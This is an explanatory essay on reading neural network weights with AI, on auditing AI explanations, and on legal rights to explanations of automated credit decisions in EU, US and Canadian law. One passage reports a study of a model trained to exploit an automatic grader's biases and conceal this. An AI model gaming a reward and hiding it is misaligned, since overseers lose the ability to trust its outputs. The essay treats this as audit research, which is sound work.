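*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of other networks. Given 17,253 numbers and no tools, Astra identified a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout. It also found a fault that trapped Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, in repetitive loops. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

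Others soon examined these results. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the game network's inputs had labels such as "agent" and corresponded to squares on the screen. He used three lines of code to turn the weights into a heat map that shows the Breakout player as a line along the bottom. Willison got Qwen 3.8 27B to repeat one of the examples on a laptop. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises the researchers for releasing complete logs but notes that some of their eight experiments cover thousands of trials and others only three or four answers to toy problems.

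The failures matter more to an auditor. Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too ready to agree with its user), but it could when it was also able to inspect their attention patterns. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a model that could not run code and describes its reading of weights as "local arithmetic plus priors", meaning some calculation and some educated guessing. The paper adds that an AI can improve a score by trying edits until one works, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the AI understood the fault. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, repairing and writing weights, found that models still lack the precision to repair networks without damaging other abilities.

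AI systems can also write a network's weights directly, which may make the network easier to read than a trained one. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 language-task networks that an AI had written for Takehi and colleagues. In these networks, 99 per cent of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. The paper calls such networks programs in network form. Writing weights directly works when somebody can state the rule the network should follow, but people usually train a network because they can't state the rule.

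### If only another AI can check the explanation

A system is scrutable only if a human can explain it correctly, whether a person or an AI found the explanation first. Suppose an AI reads a lender's network and reports that the network refuses applicants whose employer's name is misspelled. An auditor can understand that claim and test it by correcting the spelling in a hundred applications and seeing which decisions change. Goedecke's heat map did much the same for Breakout.

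Suppose the AI produces a graph with a million links, and a second AI confirms that it is correct. The auditor can repeat the verdict but can't explain the refusal, so the system does not meet the requirement. The second AI may also miss the same errors as the first. If a model reviewed Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 without tracing the computation, it would probably approve the explanation, since it also learned from texts that describe addition as carrying the 1.

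One objection is that people trust many instruments they can't check by hand. Doctors rely on blood tests without knowing the chemistry, but laboratories calibrate those tests on samples with known contents. Auditors could likewise test an AI explainer on networks with known faults. Lindsey and colleagues studied a suitable case, a model trained to exploit the biases of an automatic grader and to keep quiet about it. They found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 test conversations. One habit the grader supposedly liked was adding an unwanted verse to a poem. When they suppressed this feature and related ones, the probability that the model would add such a verse fell from about 48 to 12 per cent.

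The researchers knew what they were looking for, which made the test easier than a real audit. A fair trial would not tell the AI explainer what the faults were, and would include some networks without faults, so the auditor could count both misses and false alarms. An explainer that found 95 of 100 planted faults would be well worth using, but the auditor should report that figure as the accuracy of a detector and not claim that anyone can explain the network.

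## An Austrian refused a phone contract, and the explanation the court required

A company that uses an automated system to turn customers away may have a legal duty to explain how the system reached its answer. The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, whom the courts call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy.

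### A good score and a refusal

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more. It had sent her only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B. The company disclosed nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough. CK then sued the city, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what a proper explanation would contain. The expert said it should include the personal data D&B had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value.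 The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation.

There was good reason to want a check. The score D&B had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal indicated that she could not afford €10 a month, so even a perfect explanation of the score would not have explained the profile.

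### What the court required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A credit agency can therefore owe people this information even when another company sends the refusal.

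The CJEU ruled that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It agreed with the *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), the advice given to the judges beforehand, that this is a genuine right to an explanation. People also have a right to contest such decisions, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons.

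The judges found that a company can't meet the requirement by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used. A system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it, so a company that buys a model nobody can explain takes on a duty it may be unable to perform.

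The word "actually" matters most for an audit, because it rules out a plausible account of some other calculation. If the two results in CK's case really differed, D&B had to explain how it reached the one behind the refusal and why the other was different.

Under the judgment, the court in Vienna decides the details and could find it enough for D&B to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result.

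### Who gets to see a trade secret

D&B might still have had secrets worth protecting, and disclosing the list of other people's scores would have exposed their personal data. The CJEU held that a company that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule.

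This is a sensible compromise. A judge might let CK see which facts counted against her while keeping the exact weights secret from D&B's competitors. But CK then has to rely on someone else's check, and the official who inspects the formula needs the time and skill to notice that it doesn't produce the score.

### One refusal, several true explanations

A counterfactual explanation states how different facts would have changed a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to give people useful reasons without disclosing the model.

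A hypothetical lender awards 2 points for every €100 of monthly income and 4 for every year at the current address. It deducts 8 points for each late payment and another 8 if the applicant lives in the eastern district. It approves anyone with at least 36 points. An applicant from that district earns €2,000 a month, has spent three years at her address and has made two late payments.

score = 40 + 12 − 16 − 8 = 28

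She is 8 points short, and each of these changes would have closed the gap:

| What would have been different | Score | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €2,400 | 36 | Look for better-paid work |
| Five years at the address | 36 | Wait two years |
| Income of €2,200 and four years at the address | 36 | Wait a year and get a small rise |
| One late payment | 36 | Dispute the record, if it is wrong |
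| Three years at an address in another district | 36 | Nothing quickly |

The method's strength is that the applicant can learn from the last column what to aim for, or find an error to challenge, without studying a formula. She still needs to be careful, because changing one fact may change another. If she moved out of the eastern district, she would gain 8 points but lose the 12 for her years at the address, and her score would fall to 24.

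The weakness is that all five statements are true and the lender has to choose. Software often looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, for example by minimising

distance = Σ_i |change in fact i| / s_i

where s_i is a typical difference between applicants on fact i, which makes euros comparable with years. If that difference is €800 for income and five years for time at an address, the extra €400 has a distance of 0.5 and the extra two years a distance of 0.4. The software would tell her to wait. If applicants typically differ by only two years, the second distance becomes 1, and the software would tell her to earn more. Nothing about her or the scoring rule has changed.

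A lender could also choose the most convenient statement. It could truthfully write that she would have got the loan with an income of €2,400 and never mention that it had marked her down for her district. A letter with only that counterfactual would probably fail the CJEU's other requirement, that she be able to understand which of her data the lender used.

Even the whole table wouldn't reveal the model. The lender might take 20 points off anyone under 25, but if this applicant is 40, every row would be correct with or without that rule. She would also need a different table if the lender had picked another equally accurate model, or if it replaced this model before she found better-paid work.

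### American refusal notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

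These notices look backwards, at what counted against the applicant, and don't have to say what would have secured the loan. They also require a choice. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. With invented averages, the two methods would treat the woman from the eastern district like this:

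| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 44 | 56 |
| Years at address | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| Late payments | −16 | −14 | −8 |
| District | −8 | −2 | −2 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she lost most on district (6 points) and income (4). Compared with everyone, she lost most on income (16) and late payments (8). A lender that gave the top two reasons would mention her district only under the first comparison. SHAP's results depend on the baseline in the same way.

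The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied the duty to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The circular says that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, and it warns them that they must be able to check the accuracy of any explanation produced after the fact.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed the agency's interpretation but did not change the regulation. In NCLC (2025), the National Consumer Law Center explains how consumers' lawyers can still use all 67 withdrawn documents in court.

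The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes changes to the rules on three subjects: discouraging people from applying, special credit programmes and the "effects test", which the agency abolished. The duty to give reasons is unchanged, but abolishing the effects test makes some reasons less useful. If a borrower learns that a lender marked her down for living in a particular district, she can no longer use the regulation to challenge that practice merely because it hurts one ethnic group more than others.

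### A European right that has hardly begun

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, which covers some decisions that the GDPR right does not. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, it applies to significant decisions that a company takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply when an employee reads a credit score and makes the final decision. The company must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

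Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides a right to an explanation. Since CK's case established a strong right under the GDPR, Article 86 should matter mostly where a human took a real part in the decision. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this overlap and the restriction to high-risk systems may limit the article's practical effect. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the new right, is more hopeful. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

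It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from the Austrian social ministry, gave the date as 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the EU postponed much of the regime for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) doesn't mention Article 86, so the article appears to have kept its original date. But the regulation postponed until 2 December 2027 the rule that classifies credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk. Most likely, Article 86 is in force but has almost nothing to apply to until then. A refused applicant could argue that it already applies, because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and the list already exists.

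Some people may have to wait even longer, because the Act generally applies to high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps its 2026 scoring system unaltered might therefore not have to explain its decisions under Article 86 in 2028, though the GDPR would still require it to explain fully automated refusals. The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR too, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in the summer of 2026 that those changes were still under negotiation.

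In Canada, Guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions will cover AI and more traditional models from 1 May 2027. The Office expects banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, review each one before use and monitor it afterwards. This should give supervisors much better records than a letter to a customer would, but the guideline gives customers no right to such a letter.

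### Rules that are visible and still make no sense

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two complaints about models that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for a person to grasp. It is non-intuitive if a person can follow the rules but can't see why they should hold. A network with millions of weights may be both. A scorecard that takes off ten points for owning an old car is only non-intuitive, because an applicant can apply the rule without seeing what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

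The American commentary accepts rules of this kind. For example, a lender must disclose that it relied on the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to creditworthiness. The rule D&B described to CK was similar. If the "equal weighting" had been true, the rule would have been simple enough to work out on paper, but CK could still have asked what her date of birth or address had to do with her ability to pay €10 a month.

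Better tools for looking inside models help with the first complaint but do little about the second. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document why they built a model as they did, including how they chose the data and what they trained the model to predict. That documentation would show whether the car rule came from a large study of repayments or from a chance pattern in one year's records. It could also show that the car's age is mostly a proxy for something else, such as the district where the owner lives.

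An auditor who relies on intuition alone, though, may reject a real correlation because it looks odd or accept a prejudice because it sounds sensible. Finding a rule strange is a reason to ask for the evidence, but not enough reason to ban the rule.

### The applicant, the auditor and the engineer

The expert in Vienna and the CJEU had different readers in mind, so the expert was right to ask for a formula and the court was right to say that a formula alone would not explain anything to CK.

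Suppose the invented lender's software treats a blank in the address history as zero years. An applicant who has lived at her address for three years but left the field blank needs to know that the lender treated her as having just moved in, so that she can send proof. An auditor needs to know how many other people left the field blank and how many of them the lender wrongly refused. Finding out requires the scoring rule and many past cases, and the applicant's letter would be almost useless. The engineer has to find the step that turns a blank into a zero, a detail the applicant doesn't need in her letter.

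Even a letter that satisfies the law may fail a faithfulness test. If the lender used a neural network, it might write that it refused the loan because the applicant's income was too low, and that €2,400 would have been enough. An auditor can easily check the second statement by running the same frozen network on the application with that income. The first statement implies a general principle that low income leads to refusal. If the auditor raised the income in a hundred similar refused applications and only a dozen decisions changed, low income could hardly be the general principle, even though it was decisive for this applicant.

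Whether a court would notice an unfaithful explanation depends on what it asks for. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" gives judges a reason to demand a faithful account, but the judgment doesn't set out a test for one. With the year of scores and underlying data on the expert's list, an independent examiner could have tested D&B's account by applying its stated rule to each person and counting how often the rule gave the recorded score. Judging by the evidence before the Vienna court, the rule might not have given CK's recorded score.
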